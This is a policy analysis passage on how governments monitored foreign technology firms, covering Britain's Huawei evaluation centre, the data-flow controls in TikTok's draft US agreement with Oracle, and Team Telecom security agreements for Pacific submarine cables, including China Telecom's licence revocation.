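By then, Britain had spent more than a decade reviewing code from the Chinese company Huawei, and it published the results. Huawei makes equipment that carries phone calls and internet traffic, and British operators had bought a lot of it. In November 2010, under an arrangement with the government, the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and funded the centre, and the staff examined Huawei's products for the British government and the operators.

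Since 2014, a separate Oversight Board has supervised the centre. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chairs the Board. A senior Huawei executive is deputy chair, and the other members come from the government and the telecommunications industry. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) records that all the Board's members agreed its text. The Huawei executive must therefore have agreed to the report's criticisms of Huawei, which makes them harder to dismiss as political.

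The government tried to keep the centre independent of the company that funded it. All staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they got it, which typically took six months. The NCSC made the final decision on which products the centre examined. Each year, the accountants Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, and for 2019 they found no major concerns.

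The centre was small for the amount of equipment involved. It ended 2019 with 39 staff, after falling to 34 during the year. That year it evaluated 42 individual products and four larger systems as operators had installed them, and wrote eight further reports on particular problems. It aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. That interval may be reasonable for network equipment, but TikTok's reviewers would have had to keep up with software that changed all the time.

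#### Matching the code to the equipment

The centre received source code from Huawei, while the operators received equipment with the software already built. That software might not have matched the source code, so the centre's staff needed to establish binary equivalence, which is proof that the program running on a machine was built from the source code they had inspected.

To check whether the software on the equipment was built from the source code under review, the inspector compiles the code and compares the result, bit by bit, with the installed binary. A mismatch does not by itself prove tampering, because two builds of the same code can differ if the compiler records the time of day or the name of a folder, or if someone uses a slightly different version of a tool. A repeatable build prevents these differences by controlling the process so tightly that the same source code always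 produces the same binary.

Huawei's products didn't reliably have repeatable builds. The NCSC wanted such builds for everything in British networks, and it wanted the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) to be able to match installed binaries with its source code routinely, according to an Oversight Board report quoted in Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. HCSEC was still writing special reports on binary equivalence in 2019, nine years after it opened. The Oversight Board reported in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) that work on the problem had progressed as expected during 2020.

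TikTok's draft agreement would have avoided most of this trouble, because Oracle would have helped build the software as well as inspect it, an advantage over the British arrangement. Such involvement is easier to secure for an online service than for equipment that leaves the factory with its software installed, and it requires the company to give up a good deal of control.

#### Old components and limited assurance

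The centre also found problems in how Huawei managed software from other suppliers. Capacity Media quoted the finding that important third-party security software "was not subject to sufficient control", and that some of it would lose its existing long-term support in 2020. When a supplier stops supporting a component, it generally stops fixing newly discovered flaws, but attackers can keep looking for them, so the component can become dangerous even if its code does not change. During 2020, Huawei made considerable progress in dealing with circuit boards that contained one such old component.

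These findings gradually changed the Board's advice to the government. In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the Board was content that the risks from Huawei's involvement in critical networks had been "sufficiently mitigated". In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report* (2018), it could give only "limited assurance" that the risks would be possible to mitigate in the long term.

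Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware* quotes the Board as attributing its concerns to "the proper functioning of the mitigation strategy". In other words, the reviewers had learned more about how Huawei made its software and were less confident as a result. Their earlier, more reassuring verdict may have reflected how little they knew, and Huawei's products hadn't necessarily become worse in those two years.

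The 2019 report identified further serious defects and again gave only limited assurance. Li and Soo's *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws, rules out Chinese state* said that the Board had ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a law firm's summary, said more cautiously that the Board did not believe the defects came from interference. The cautious wording seems safer, because reviewers can recognise careless engineering when they find it everywhere but would struggle to pick out a few deliberate flaws among hundreds of accidental ones. Careless code is also dangerous in itself, because any state or criminal who finds a flaw can use it.

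A year later, little had improved. Converge Digest's *UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation* noted that the 2020 report discussed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use. Huawei had proposed a programme to transform its software development, but the Oversight Board said it had not yet seen anything to give it confidence that the company could complete the relevant parts. The Board added that British networks were no more vulnerable than the year before, but it expected future products to be difficult to manage until Huawei corrected the underlying faults.

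In 2020, Huawei made steady progress on the specific problems the centre had reported, but the centre kept finding new ones, and the Oversight Board concluded that the overall quality of the software had not improved. A company can fix every reported fault and still produce similar ones. The inspectors at Banbury could describe Huawei's methods in detail, but they couldn't make its engineers in China change them.

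#### What followed

The decision to remove Huawei came from outside this process, and the Oversight Board had no input into it. In May 2020, the United States tightened its sanctions on the company, restricting its access to chips made with American technology. As a result, the NCSC doubted that it could still vouch for future Huawei equipment, which would have to use other parts. In July, the British government announced that operators must stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and remove existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

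The centre kept operating because much of Huawei's equipment would stay in British networks for years, but two problems put some strain on its independence. Parliament was considering a bill that would give ministers powers over equipment from particular suppliers, and the uncertainty led to a contractual problem that in practice limited which products the NCSC could choose for examination. The auditors also found that a letter of authority, which the centre needed to continue working independently of Huawei's headquarters, had arrived late. The Board was satisfied overall with the centre's independence in 2020, but it told Huawei that no contract or negotiation should restrict what the NCSC could ask the centre to examine.

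## Monitoring data flows and staff access

Code inspection can show what a program is able to do with users' data, but someone also has to monitor where the data goes. Article XI of the August 2022 draft agreement, printed in the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix Volume I of II*, describes how Oracle and the third-party monitor would have done this at TikTok without owning the data. The US subsidiary would have sorted the data into classes and kept the sensitive class in a closed environment at Oracle. Oracle would have monitored the gateways through which data left, and only a limited group of people could have accessed the environment.

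### Protected, public and excepted data

The rules applied to American users, so the companies first had to determine which users were American. They would have relied on information collected at registration, starting with the country code of the phone's SIM card and then the IP address, which shows roughly where an internet connection is. An American who opened an account in Paris with a French SIM card would not have been covered unless she asked TikTok to reclassify her.

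The draft classed data as protected by default. Protected data covered anything TikTok collected from an American user, including private messages, unpublished videos, contact lists, search history, typing patterns and the phone's location. It also included anonymised and aggregated data.

Public data meant content that other users could generally see, such as published videos and comments. ByteDance could receive it in bulk, faster than ordinary internet users could collect it, because the global service shows American videos to people elsewhere. The US subsidiary couldn't give ByteDance reports that revealed more than an ordinary user could work out without approval from the subsidiary's security committee. This restriction had limited value because ByteDance could analyse the bulk data itself.

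Excepted data could leave even though it came from American users' activity. The draft listed these exceptions and allowed the companies to add others only with the monitoring agencies' written consent:

| Exception | What ByteDance could receive | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Creator data | Data that creators choose to share to advance their commercial position | The creator must have a promotional contract with TikTok |
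| Engineering and business data | Measurements of how the app and the business perform | Only the fields and formats listed in an annex |
| Interoperability data | Data for making the American and global services work together | Only the fields and formats listed in an annex |
| E-commerce data | Data needed for purchases in the app | TikTok must notify the buyer first; after a year, normally only the US subsidiary keeps the data |
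| Routing data | Coded versions of usernames, phone numbers and email addresses | Only for deciding whether a user belongs on the American platform |

David Newman, the Justice Department official who doubted that Oracle could review all the code, called excepted data "a large loophole". He objected in his declaration (Supreme Court of the United States, *Joint Appendix Volume II of II*) that users could opt into it, which would leave a national security decision to private parties. The draft's opt-in was narrower than he suggested, because it covered only creators with a promotional contract. The engineering, business and e-commerce exceptions were probably more important, since they could cover a very large number of people who had never opted in.

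### The closed environment

Protected data had to stay in the United States, inside Oracle's cloud, with limited exceptions. The subsidiary's staff in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could work on the data remotely through that cloud. Some video delivery servers had to be outside the cloud, closer to viewers. The ones that the subsidiary ran itself could handle IP addresses but no other protected data, unless the agencies approved.

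A gateway is a checkpoint between two networks. For example, if a ByteDance team needed daily figures on app crashes, the subsidiary would prepare a file, and the gateway could compare its fields with the approved list, record the transfer and let the file through. If someone had added a column of email addresses, the gateway should stop the file. Oracle had to monitor everything that the American platform exchanged with ByteDance's systems or any other computer on the internet. It could block whatever it considered unexpected, and it had one day to report traffic that might have given someone unauthorised access. The companies also had to ensure that encryption didn't prevent Oracle from doing this.

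If the agencies wanted proof, the subsidiary had to provide the gateway logs, interviews with staff, and a review showing that excepted data could not leave by any other route. That review was at least as important as the logs, because a gateway can't record a file that never passes through it.

A gateway can also approve a file that contains disguised data. It can check that a field contains a six-digit number, but not that the number is really a crash code, so a programmer could split a phone number between two such fields. To catch this, Oracle would have to find the source code that does it or notice that the numbers didn't match any real crashes.

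Staff needed separate credentials and more than one proof of identity to enter the closed environment. Oracle could give the credentials only to people whose jobs required access, and the controls had to restrict access by physical location as far as possible. Nobody could transfer protected data to a "restricted person" without the agencies' approval. That category included anyone living or working in China, whatever their nationality.

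Some employees of ByteDance and TikTok's American company could still have seen certain protected data fields under a "limited access protocol", for legal work, compliance and emergencies. The companies had to specify the circumstances, staff and fields in advance, and the agencies could object. Newman listed suicide attempts, terrorism, threats to employees, fraud, foreign influence campaigns, lawsuits and compliance investigations among the planned uses.

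Most of these uses are reasonable, but they could also serve as pretexts. If a Chinese official wanted a dissident's IP address, a ByteDance employee could open a fraud case on the dissident's account. Newman thought it would be impossible to ensure that staff used the protocol only for legitimate purposes. That seems too pessimistic for individual requests, because the employee would have had to work in an environment that Oracle could audit. A monitor could sample fraud cases and ask to see the evidence of fraud. This wouldn't catch every false case, but an employee who opened one would run a real risk of being caught.

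### Deleting what ByteDance already had

The draft required the companies to delete data about a person's interactions with content, such as which videos they had watched or liked, within 18 months. That deadline didn't cover phone numbers, contact lists or private messages. Newman described it more broadly, as a deadline for deleting protected data.

ByteDance would also have had to hand over the protected data it already held and, within 120 days of confirming the transfer, destroy its own copies everywhere. An auditor would then have checked the American systems, and another outside firm would have helped verify the deletion worldwide. The agencies could have rejected either firm. After that, ByteDance would have had to certify every year that it neither held protected data nor had access to it.

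The draft called for "irretrievable" destruction but required only "Clear", the lowest of three levels in guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. Clear protects against ordinary recovery tools, but not against a well-equipped laboratory. A higher standard would have made data on old disks harder to recover, but it would not have helped with undisclosed copies. Auditors can search the systems they know about and interview the people who ran them, but they can't prove that no employee kept a copy on a private drive.

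### A permitted transfer with two uses

The annexes that list the excepted fields are sealed, but the court file includes a public glossary. It defines "geo" as geographic information down to the city, and "query" as a search term for which someone can request totals, such as how many users searched for "superbowl2020". If the annexes let ByteDance combine the two and receive a daily list of the thousand most common searches in each American city, an advertising team could use the list to sell walking boots where people are searching for hiking trails.

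An intelligence officer could use the same file to watch a town beside an army base. Searches there for "deployment packing list" might jump from about 20 a day to 600, while searches about storing a car also rise. The officer could infer that a unit was about to leave, perhaps before the Army announced it. The file would name nobody and contain only approved fields. Oracle would see nothing unusual at the gateway, because the advertising team receives the same file every day and the officer would filter it in Beijing.

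Newman wrote that Oracle and the other monitors could see that data had gone back to ByteDance but had no way to tell legitimate transfers from "nefarious" ones. He argued that they would have had to sift enormous volumes of data with untested tools, and that they couldn't see what ByteDance did with the data afterwards or what it discussed with Chinese officials.

His argument is strong for bulk transfers like the search file, where the harm comes from a second use of data that ByteDance had a good reason to receive. Hiring more monitors or keeping better logs wouldn't solve this. The companies could send less, for example by reporting totals by state instead of by city, or monthly instead of daily. That would make the file much less useful to the officer, but also to the advertising team. Whether a set of exceptions is safe therefore depends largely on the details in the sealed annexes.

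TikTok's best answer is that, under the draft agreement, the agencies could have examined every field before signing and refused those that revealed too much, and ByteDance couldn't have added a field afterwards without their consent. This is a real safeguard, but it requires officials to foresee how an intelligence service might combine harmless-looking fields. Officials also had a difficult start, because in October 2022, two months after receiving the draft, the government was still asking ByteDance for drafts of annexes it hadn't provided.

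TikTok's expert Steven Weber argued that China could buy Americans' data on the open market. One of Newman's examples supports this claim. In 2019, New York Times journalists tracked military officials with security clearances on their way home, using location data that companies were buying and selling. But brokers are much less likely to sell people's private messages or daily records of what they watch on TikTok, so the market isn't a full substitute for access to the platform.

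### What anonymisation can hide

Newman used the New York Times case mainly to argue that anonymised data rarely stays anonymous. The journalists had started with records that contained no names. He also cited a 2019 study estimating that 15 demographic attributes could correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

That percentage applies to data with a separate record for each person. It would be a serious objection if ByteDance received a record of each user's age, city, phone model and shopping habits, but it has little relevance to a table of totals. Totals can still expose someone when the numbers are small. If 12 people in a town searched for a certain clinic and 11 of them were under 55, a neighbour might guess who the twelfth was. A rule against releasing small totals would prevent most such cases.

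The rule wouldn't have hidden the army unit, because 600 searches is a large total. In another of Newman's examples, a fitness app published a worldwide map of its users' combined activity in 2018, and researchers used it to locate military sites. Anonymised data can protect individuals and still reveal what a group of them is doing.

Hashing the phone numbers in the routing exception would have given them limited protection. A hash is a string of characters that a formula produces from the phone number, and it is hard to reverse. But an American phone number has only ten digits, so a computer can run every possible number through a common formula in minutes and look for matches. A secret key would stop outsiders from doing this, but it might not stop ByteDance, whose systems would probably need to produce matching hashes to recognise American users. Although the draft allowed ByteDance to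 use the hashes only for routing, a monitor would have had trouble detecting any other use.

### Journalists, spreadsheets and chat messages in 2022

In a 2024 reply to press reports, TikTok said that it had put its main data control in place in January 2023 by isolating the environment for protected data under the US subsidiary's supervision, and that outsiders had been unable to reach new protected data since. The best-documented misuse of American data happened before then.

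In December 2022, ByteDance announced that some employees had improperly obtained data on American users, including journalists. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, said the employees had "misused their authority" (Wagner, 2022, *TikTok's latest data privacy blunder will 'significantly' undermine public trust*). Newman, citing Forbes, reported that ByteDance fired four internal auditors for tracking journalists' IP addresses. Someone looking for a journalist's source could use such addresses to check whether the journalist and an employee had been in the same place.

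TikTok had already set up the US subsidiary in May 2022, and Newman took the case as evidence that ByteDance's staff still had considerable access despite the subsidiary's nominal independence. He acknowledged that ByteDance had no obligation to the government under the unsigned agreement. The employees were therefore acting without the controls in place, so the case can't show that the controls failed.

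Article XI would have made the tracking harder. IP addresses were protected data, so the auditors would have needed an exception to see them. They might have tried to use the limited access protocol by describing their search for a source as a compliance investigation. Oracle could then have had a record of who looked up which accounts, and a monitor who saw that several belonged to journalists would have had good reason to question the search.

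In *Some ex-TikTok employees say the social media service worked closely with its...* (Sternlicht, 2024), Evan Turner, a data scientist at TikTok from April to September 2022, said he emailed spreadsheets to ByteDance workers in Beijing about every two weeks. The spreadsheets contained the names, email addresses, IP addresses and locations of hundreds of thousands of American users, and his team used them to study which kinds of video were popular in different places. Turner officially reported to a manager in Seattle, but he said he actually answered to an executive in Beijing.

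If Turner's account is accurate, TikTok was sending personal data to China after Project Texas began but before the company says it closed off the data. Two academics Sternlicht consulted disagreed about how serious this was. Anton Dahbura of Johns Hopkins found it very concerning, because even a small spreadsheet can do great harm to particular people. Jon Lindsay of Georgia Tech attributed it to the difficulties a growing company has in moving its work. Both could be right, because an intelligence service can use a spreadsheet even if someone sent it only out of habit.

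The government had a broader complaint about Lark, ByteDance's internal messaging system. Newman summarised voluntary interviews in which people who knew TikTok's operations said that employees had sent significant amounts of restricted American data through Lark while solving everyday problems, and that the data ended up on servers in China. Around 2022, TikTok began a project to find and remove it. The interviewees also described a search tool in Lark, used until at least 2022, that let staff in the United States and China collect information on users in bulk according to their views on topics like gun control, abortion and religion. Newman didn't name the interviewees, so outsiders can't judge how much they knew.

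Patrick Spaulding Ryan, who managed security engineering projects at TikTok until June 2022, similarly told Fortune (2024) that staff routinely shared user data on internal systems that ByteDance controlled. Lindsay called the former employees' worries about Lark "paranoia", because ByteDance sold the software to other companies and would lose customers if anyone discovered a back door. That is a reasonable argument against deliberate spying through the software, but an employee can paste a customer's details into a chat without a back door, and the message doesn't pass through the gateway for approved data. ByteDance's negotiators nevertheless told the government that the US subsidiary's staff would keep using Lark under the agreement.

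### Reports of leakage after January 2023

Evidence from the later period is more limited. In January 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that managers sometimes told staff to share American users' data with ByteDance colleagues outside the official channels. This report is more damaging to Project Texas than Turner's story, because it suggests that employees were bypassing existing controls.

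Sternlicht interviewed 11 former employees, four of whom had worked at TikTok as recently as 2023. Many of the 11 said that at least some of TikTok's operations were intertwined with ByteDance's and that its independence was largely cosmetic. But her most detailed example of data going to China came from Turner, who had left in 2022. Nnete Matima, who sold Lark to other businesses until August 2023, said she could never get a firm answer about where it stored customers' data. Her account gives reason to be suspicious of Lark, but it isn't evidence that TikTok's protected data was leaking.

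TikTok called the claims "completely unfounded" and blamed disgruntled former employees. In a long rebuttal on X, reported by ACS, it also called the account of a cosmetic separation "factually inaccurate". TikTok had some grounds for questioning their motives, since it had fired four of the 11 and four had filed complaints against it with government agencies. But one of them, a manager who had joined in 2020 and left recently, said that Project Texas had made a "significant difference" to the security of users' data.

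TikTok's own statements suggest that the separation was real but unfinished. In late April 2024, a spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that isolating American data was "ongoing" and gave no completion date. TikTok could still have closed off new data in January 2023 if older copies remained elsewhere, and Chew had told Congress in March 2023 that the company was still deleting old data from servers in Virginia and Singapore. In December 2023, according to a memo seen by the Wall Street Journal, TikTok was also planning to give Project Texas staff new devices and communication tools because the staff worried that ByteDance could access their existing ones.

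An independent audit could have settled much of this by comparing the gateway logs with what employees said and checking their chat messages for user data. But the planned third-party monitor and annual auditor never started work. Newman wrote in July 2024 that, as he understood it, audits of the US subsidiary were still taking place in China.

### What the joint venture has announced

TikTok's US joint venture, formed in January 2026, said it would keep American users' data in Oracle's US cloud and have outside experts audit and certify its privacy and cybersecurity programme. The programme is to follow NIST's standards, the international security standard ISO 27001, and federal security requirements for business dealings that could give certain foreign countries access to Americans' data. ISO 27001 certification would show that the venture manages security risks systematically, but not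 which data ByteDance receives.

ByteDance may still receive quite a lot of data. According to the same announcement, TikTok's global business continues to run e-commerce, advertising and marketing in the United States, and manages how the American service connects with the rest of the world. Several exceptions in the 2022 draft were for these same activities. The venture doesn't appear to have published a list of the data that may leave, the names of its auditors, or any audit report. The 2022 draft would have sent audit results to government agencies and not to the public, so officials may know more about the venture's controls than its users do.

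## Monitoring networks and facilities under Team Telecom agreements

An agreement about a submarine cable mostly covers fixed facilities, such as the control room and the equipment in the landing station, where the cable comes ashore. TikTok's overseers would have had to follow data that people could copy, relabel and reuse. Several of Team Telecom's agreements are public, so outsiders can see what companies promised. China Telecom's case also shows how slowly the government learned that the company had broken its promises.

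### Two Pacific cables

The Hawaiki Cable connects the United States with Australia and New Zealand. Hawaiki's letter to the departments of Homeland Security and Defense replaced the company's 2017 promises with 17 sections of new ones (Hawaiki, 2019).

The American companies Google and Meta own part of the Pacific Light Cable Network, but the security agencies were worried about their partner, Pacific Light Data. The original 2017 plan included a link to Hong Kong. The Los Angeles Times (2021) reported that in 2020 the agencies asked the FCC to refuse that link because it would give China a way to acquire Americans' personal data. The agencies described Pacific Light Data as a subsidiary of Dr. Peng Telecom & Media Group, a company from mainland China.

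Google and Meta then sought a licence for Taiwan and the Philippines only, and each signed a security agreement. Team Telecom told the FCC that it had no objection if the licence depended on both agreements, and the FCC granted it on that basis. Pacific Light Data still owned four pairs of fibres in the same cable, however. The Department of Justice's *National Security Agreement* with Google, which Google signed in December 2021, therefore had to shut a part-owner out of the system. (A Google subsidiary took on most of the duties, but "Google" will do for both.)

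The Hawaiki and Google agreements have much the same structure, though Google's is longer and usually stricter:

| Duty | Hawaiki, 2019 | Google, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| List the principal equipment | Within 30 business days of signing | Within 60 days of signing |
| Give notice before modifying it | 10 business days | 15 days |
| Give notice before changing a supplier | 30 business days | 30 days |
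| Be able to cut off traffic to the United States | "Promptly" | Within 24 hours of notice |
| Report a security incident | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours |
| Admit government inspectors | On advance notice | On 48 hours' notice, or none in an emergency |
| Submit to an outside audit | If the agencies ask, normally no more than once a year | If the agencies ask, normally no more than once a year |

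### Equipment, suppliers and the control room

Principal equipment means the main electronic parts of the cable system, including the routers and servers on land, the machines that power the cable, the undersea repeaters that boost the signal, and the software that manages them. Both companies had to list the maker and the model or version number of each item, and name the contractors who install, operate or maintain it. Officials could then check for manufacturers they distrusted.

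The agencies could reject an item, but the company did not have to remove it, so a suspect router could keep carrying traffic during the dispute. After a rejection, the company could not expand its use of the item and needed written permission to upgrade, replace or service it. A router will eventually fail without servicing, so the company would have a strong reason to settle the dispute.

When Hawaiki wanted to use a new supplier, the agencies' silence did not count as consent, though TikTok's draft treated their silence on a proposed monitor as consent. The rules for repairs were less strict. Hawaiki could replace a part ten business days after giving notice, but the agencies had 30 business days to object, so the new part could run for about four weeks before the deadline to object. After a breakdown, Hawaiki could make the repair first and explain it later.

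Staff at the network operations centre monitor the cable and can switch off equipment or change its settings without visiting the landing station. Google had to keep any centre with access to the American end of the cable in the United States and staff it with people the agencies had approved. The Department of Justice's *National Security Agreement* with Meta allowed an overseas centre with the agencies' written permission. Hawaiki only had to disclose where its centres were.

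Many of Meta's duties covered only equipment used exclusively for its own link to the Philippines. Google's agreement covered the shared equipment that its link to Taiwan needed, so the two agreements seem to have divided the system between them.

All three companies had to be able to cut off traffic from inside the United States. This safeguard is useful because officials can use it without having to prove anything first. If they suspected that a foreign intelligence service had got into a control room, they could have the link cut before investigating. They would probably do so only in a serious case, since every customer on the link would lose service.

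### Staff, visitors and incident reports

Google had to run criminal and public records checks on anyone who could reach the American equipment over the network, and on anyone responsible for securing it. It then had to send the agencies a list of these people with their passport details, dates of birth and any past service for a foreign government. If the agencies objected to someone, Google had to end that person's access immediately.

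Google had to get approval before giving anyone new unescorted access to the landing station, and anyone without such access needed an escort. Google also had to keep logs of physical access, including 18 months of records on escorted visitors. An emergency repair could go ahead without approval, but Google had to describe it to the agencies within ten days.

Pacific Light Data could not operate any equipment on Google's link or have access to it. Google also could not put its equipment in a space that Pacific Light Data owned or could enter, unless the agencies approved.

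Both Hawaiki and Google had 48 hours to report unauthorised access or a material breach of the agreement. Google's agreement listed many more reportable incidents, including some failed attempts to break in. Its contractors had 48 hours to tell Google about a security breach, and Google then had 48 hours to tell the agencies, so the government might not hear until four days after a contractor learned of the breach. The delay could be far longer if nobody noticed the intrusion, because the reporting period began only when the company or its contractor learned of it.

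Neither agreement required a permanent third-party monitor like the one in TikTok's draft. The agencies could order an audit by a firm that the company nominated and paid, but they had to approve the firm, its methods and the scope of its work. Hawaiki had to disclose any work the auditor had done for it in the previous five years. The auditor would send its reports to both the company and the agencies, but had to meet the agencies alone if they asked.

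### What an auditor can establish on site

An auditor at a landing station can start by checking each machine's label and software version against the equipment list. The company has to explain any router that isn't listed. The auditor can then follow the fibres out of the room and check that each leads to a connection on the network map. A device that splits the light in a fibre can copy all the traffic passing through it, but someone has to install it, and an auditor tracing the fibres has a good chance of finding it.

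Next, she could compare the door logs with the list of approved staff. If the logs show an unlisted engineer alone in the equipment room, she has found a probable breach, even if she doesn't know why the engineer was there. In the control room, she could list every account that can change the cable's settings and check where its users log in from. She could also ask the staff to cut off a spare circuit and time them.

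These checks are fairly easy because the company has already documented what they should find. An employee's intentions leave much less evidence. If an approved engineer photographed the network map for a foreign government, for example, the door log would record only his entry.

One duty in Google's agreement does depend on intentions. Google had 48 hours to report if it had reason to believe that Pacific Light Data was trying to influence its business "in a manner intended to adversely affect the performance" of the cable. If Pacific Light Data asked for a different repair schedule, it might be trying to save money or to leave the cable vulnerable. An auditor could confirm that Google had trained its staff to report such approaches, but not that they had recognised every one.

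Even physical checks have limits. Inspectors can't tell from a machine's label whether someone has altered a chip inside it, and they can't easily inspect a repeater on the seabed. They see a station only on the day they visit, and 48 hours' notice gives the company time to disconnect equipment. Continuous records help with this, provided the company can't edit them.

Monitoring is also harder because the cable ends in Taiwan. The agreement barred Google from connecting its link directly to a cable between Taiwan and Hong Kong, or building the equivalent of a direct link from the United States to Hong Kong. An auditor could check compliance from the network map. But data that lands in Taiwan can travel on by many indirect routes, so Google also had to assess the risks to sensitive data each year, including after the data left the cable. Any outside auditor had to evaluate that assessment.

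### China Telecom's broken promises

In July 2007, China Telecom Americas, the American subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned carrier, sent the Justice Department, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security a letter containing five provisions. These included promises to take "all practicable measures" to prevent unauthorised access to its American records, and to notify the agencies of any application it made to the FCC. The FCC made compliance with the letter a condition of the company's international licences.

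The agencies rarely made site visits. In *Threats to U.S. Networks* (2020), the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted two visits to China Telecom in more than ten years, and two to ComNet, another Chinese state-owned carrier with a security agreement. China Telecom said it had written to or met with Team Telecom at least 90 times since 2016, but the FCC's *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021) noted that the company had produced no documents of its own to support this. According to China Telecom, officials first asked about its cybersecurity practices in April 2018, almost 11 years after its letter of assurances.

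In June 2018, the agencies asked for copies of the company's cybersecurity policies. The Justice Department sent five follow-up emails before the company supplied an information security policy in December. The company argued that the 2007 letter had not required a formal policy and that there had initially been no deadline. The FCC was unconvinced, partly because the company had not raised these points during those six months. But the agencies had left room for this argument. The Hawaiki and Google agreements, by contrast, both required written security policies within about three months of signing, subject to the agencies' approval.

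The company was also slow to disclose where it kept its records. While negotiating the letter, it had assured the government that it would give notice before storing any American business records abroad. In January 2016, it disclosed that it had stored some abroad at times between May 2013 and June 2014, and said that American records had been in California since then. But according to the Senate report, which the FCC quoted, the company admitted that in 2015 it had begun moving new customers' information onto a web platform in China. In March 2021, people in China could still open American records through a shared database.

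China Telecom said that letting people abroad open records was different from storing the records abroad, and that the letter did not require notice of such access. The distinction makes little practical difference, since someone in Beijing who can open a record can usually copy it. An auditor could have found the foreign access by checking who had accounts on the database.

The other breach was even easier to detect. The company twice applied to the FCC for codes that telephone networks use to route signalling messages between countries, without telling the security agencies. The government already had both applications, so an official who compared the FCC's files with the company's notices would have seen the omission.

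In April 2020, the Justice Department and other agencies recommended revoking China Telecom's licence. The FCC did so in the autumn of 2021 and gave the company 60 days to stop the services that needed one. It found that China Telecom had wilfully violated two of the letter's five provisions. It found separately that Chinese state ownership created an unacceptable risk, and that further mitigation would not solve the problem because such measures depend on trust, which the company had lost.

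#### The court ruling

The D.C. Circuit rejected China Telecom's challenge to the order in *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), holding that the security risk and the breaches were each sufficient grounds for revocation. The company argued that it had to notify the agencies only of important applications, but the court held that "material" in the letter described changes of fact, and that the company had to notify the agencies of every application.

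On the question of the records, the D.C. Circuit deferred to the government's view of what "all practicable measures" required. The vague wording therefore helped the government in court but would have given an inspector much less guidance beforehand. The later agreements tie similar promises to recognised security standards, which an auditor can use as a checklist.

China Telecom called the fear of espionage speculative. The judges replied that the FCC didn't have to wait for harm, and noted that the company had not disputed its ability to monitor unencrypted traffic or reroute communications through China. They were reviewing whether the FCC had acted reasonably, relied only on the unclassified evidence, and did not find that the company had spied on anyone.

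China Telecom asked for a chance to correct its conduct, but conceded that it could not "conceivably come into compliance" in a way that would satisfy the government, because its ownership and a change in American policy towards China were part of the problem. Better monitoring would have caught its breaches of the security agreement years earlier, but probably wouldn't have saved its licence. China Unicom, another state-owned carrier, also lost its licences, although it had no security agreement to breach. The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), with one judge dissenting.

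The FCC can use a consent decree as a milder option for companies whose owners it finds acceptable. This is a negotiated settlement in which a company typically pays a penalty and accepts a plan to improve its compliance. In 2024, the FCC reached one with Liberty Latin America, which runs phone and internet services in Puerto Rico. A consent decree suits a breach that better procedures could prevent, and the government no longer saw China Telecom's case that way.

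### The complaint about unrelated conditions

Cable companies complain that Team Telecom uses its influence over licences to obtain commitments that have little to do with the risk under review. A company that has spent heavily on a cable needs a licence to land it, so it is in a poor position to refuse.

Google's agreement gives this complaint some support. It required Google to keep pursuing new connection points in Asian countries such as Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam, and to offer the agencies a briefing on its progress at least twice a year. Companies normally decide where to build networks on commercial grounds. Google also had to get the US Navy's approval before using the undersea part of the cable for acoustic sensing, which uses the fibre to detect vibrations along its length. The Navy was presumably concerned that this could reveal information about its submarines, a risk unrelated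 to who owns Pacific Light Data.

The government could reply that the law lets the President withhold a cable licence to promote the security of the United States, a much broader purpose than checking who owns the cable. The subtitle of the Department of Justice's *Team Telecom Recommends FCC Grant Google and Meta Licenses for Undersea Cable* presents more varied connections across the Pacific as one of the aims. When the agreements were announced, Matthew Olsen, then head of the department's National Security Division, told the Los Angeles Times that they reflected "the current threat environment".

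This reply is fairly convincing for the connection points. The agencies had objected to a direct link with Hong Kong, and refusing one cable would achieve little if Google's traffic kept passing through the same few places. The duty was also mild, because Google had to pursue new connections and report on them but had no target to meet. The Navy's condition is sensible too, but it would be just as sensible for a cable with no foreign owner. The FCC could apply such a condition to everyone through a public rule, so that a company's obligations wouldn't depend on whether it needed Team Telecom's approval.

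An ordinary contract would also have given Google more protection against later demands. If the agencies decided that the terms had become inadequate, Google had to address their concerns to their satisfaction. A security agreement may need this flexibility because threats change, but it means a company can't know how much compliance will eventually cost.

### The cable rules of 2025 and 2026

The FCC has begun to turn conditions like these into general rules. In 2025, it completed its first comprehensive update of the submarine cable rules in 25 years. It adopted a presumption against licensing certain applicants controlled by a "foreign adversary", a legal category that includes China. Licence holders may not make certain deals to lease out cable capacity, and must certify whether they use equipment or services that the FCC has listed as security risks.

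These rules reduce the need for monitoring by excluding some owners and equipment from the start. An inspector can check a ban on a manufacturer by reading labels, but would have to test the manufacturer's equipment to check a promise that it is safe. However, a ban also excludes companies that would have kept their promises.

The FCC's *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), a draft order scheduled for a vote on 25 June 2026, would require licences for the owners and operators of submarine line terminal equipment, the machines at each end of a cable that send and receive its signals. The existing licensing rules don't cover companies that control this equipment without holding the cable's licence. The draft would give most such companies a licence automatically, with conditions and reporting duties. It would also ban principal equipment made by companies under a foreign adversary's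 control.

Under the draft, an application that met ten security standards would normally go ahead without a referral to Team Telecom, which could save a company months. The standards include tighter physical and network security, incident reporting, outside audits, and no connections to foreign adversaries' cables. Much of this resembles what Google and Hawaiki accepted in private negotiations, but every applicant could read the terms in advance.

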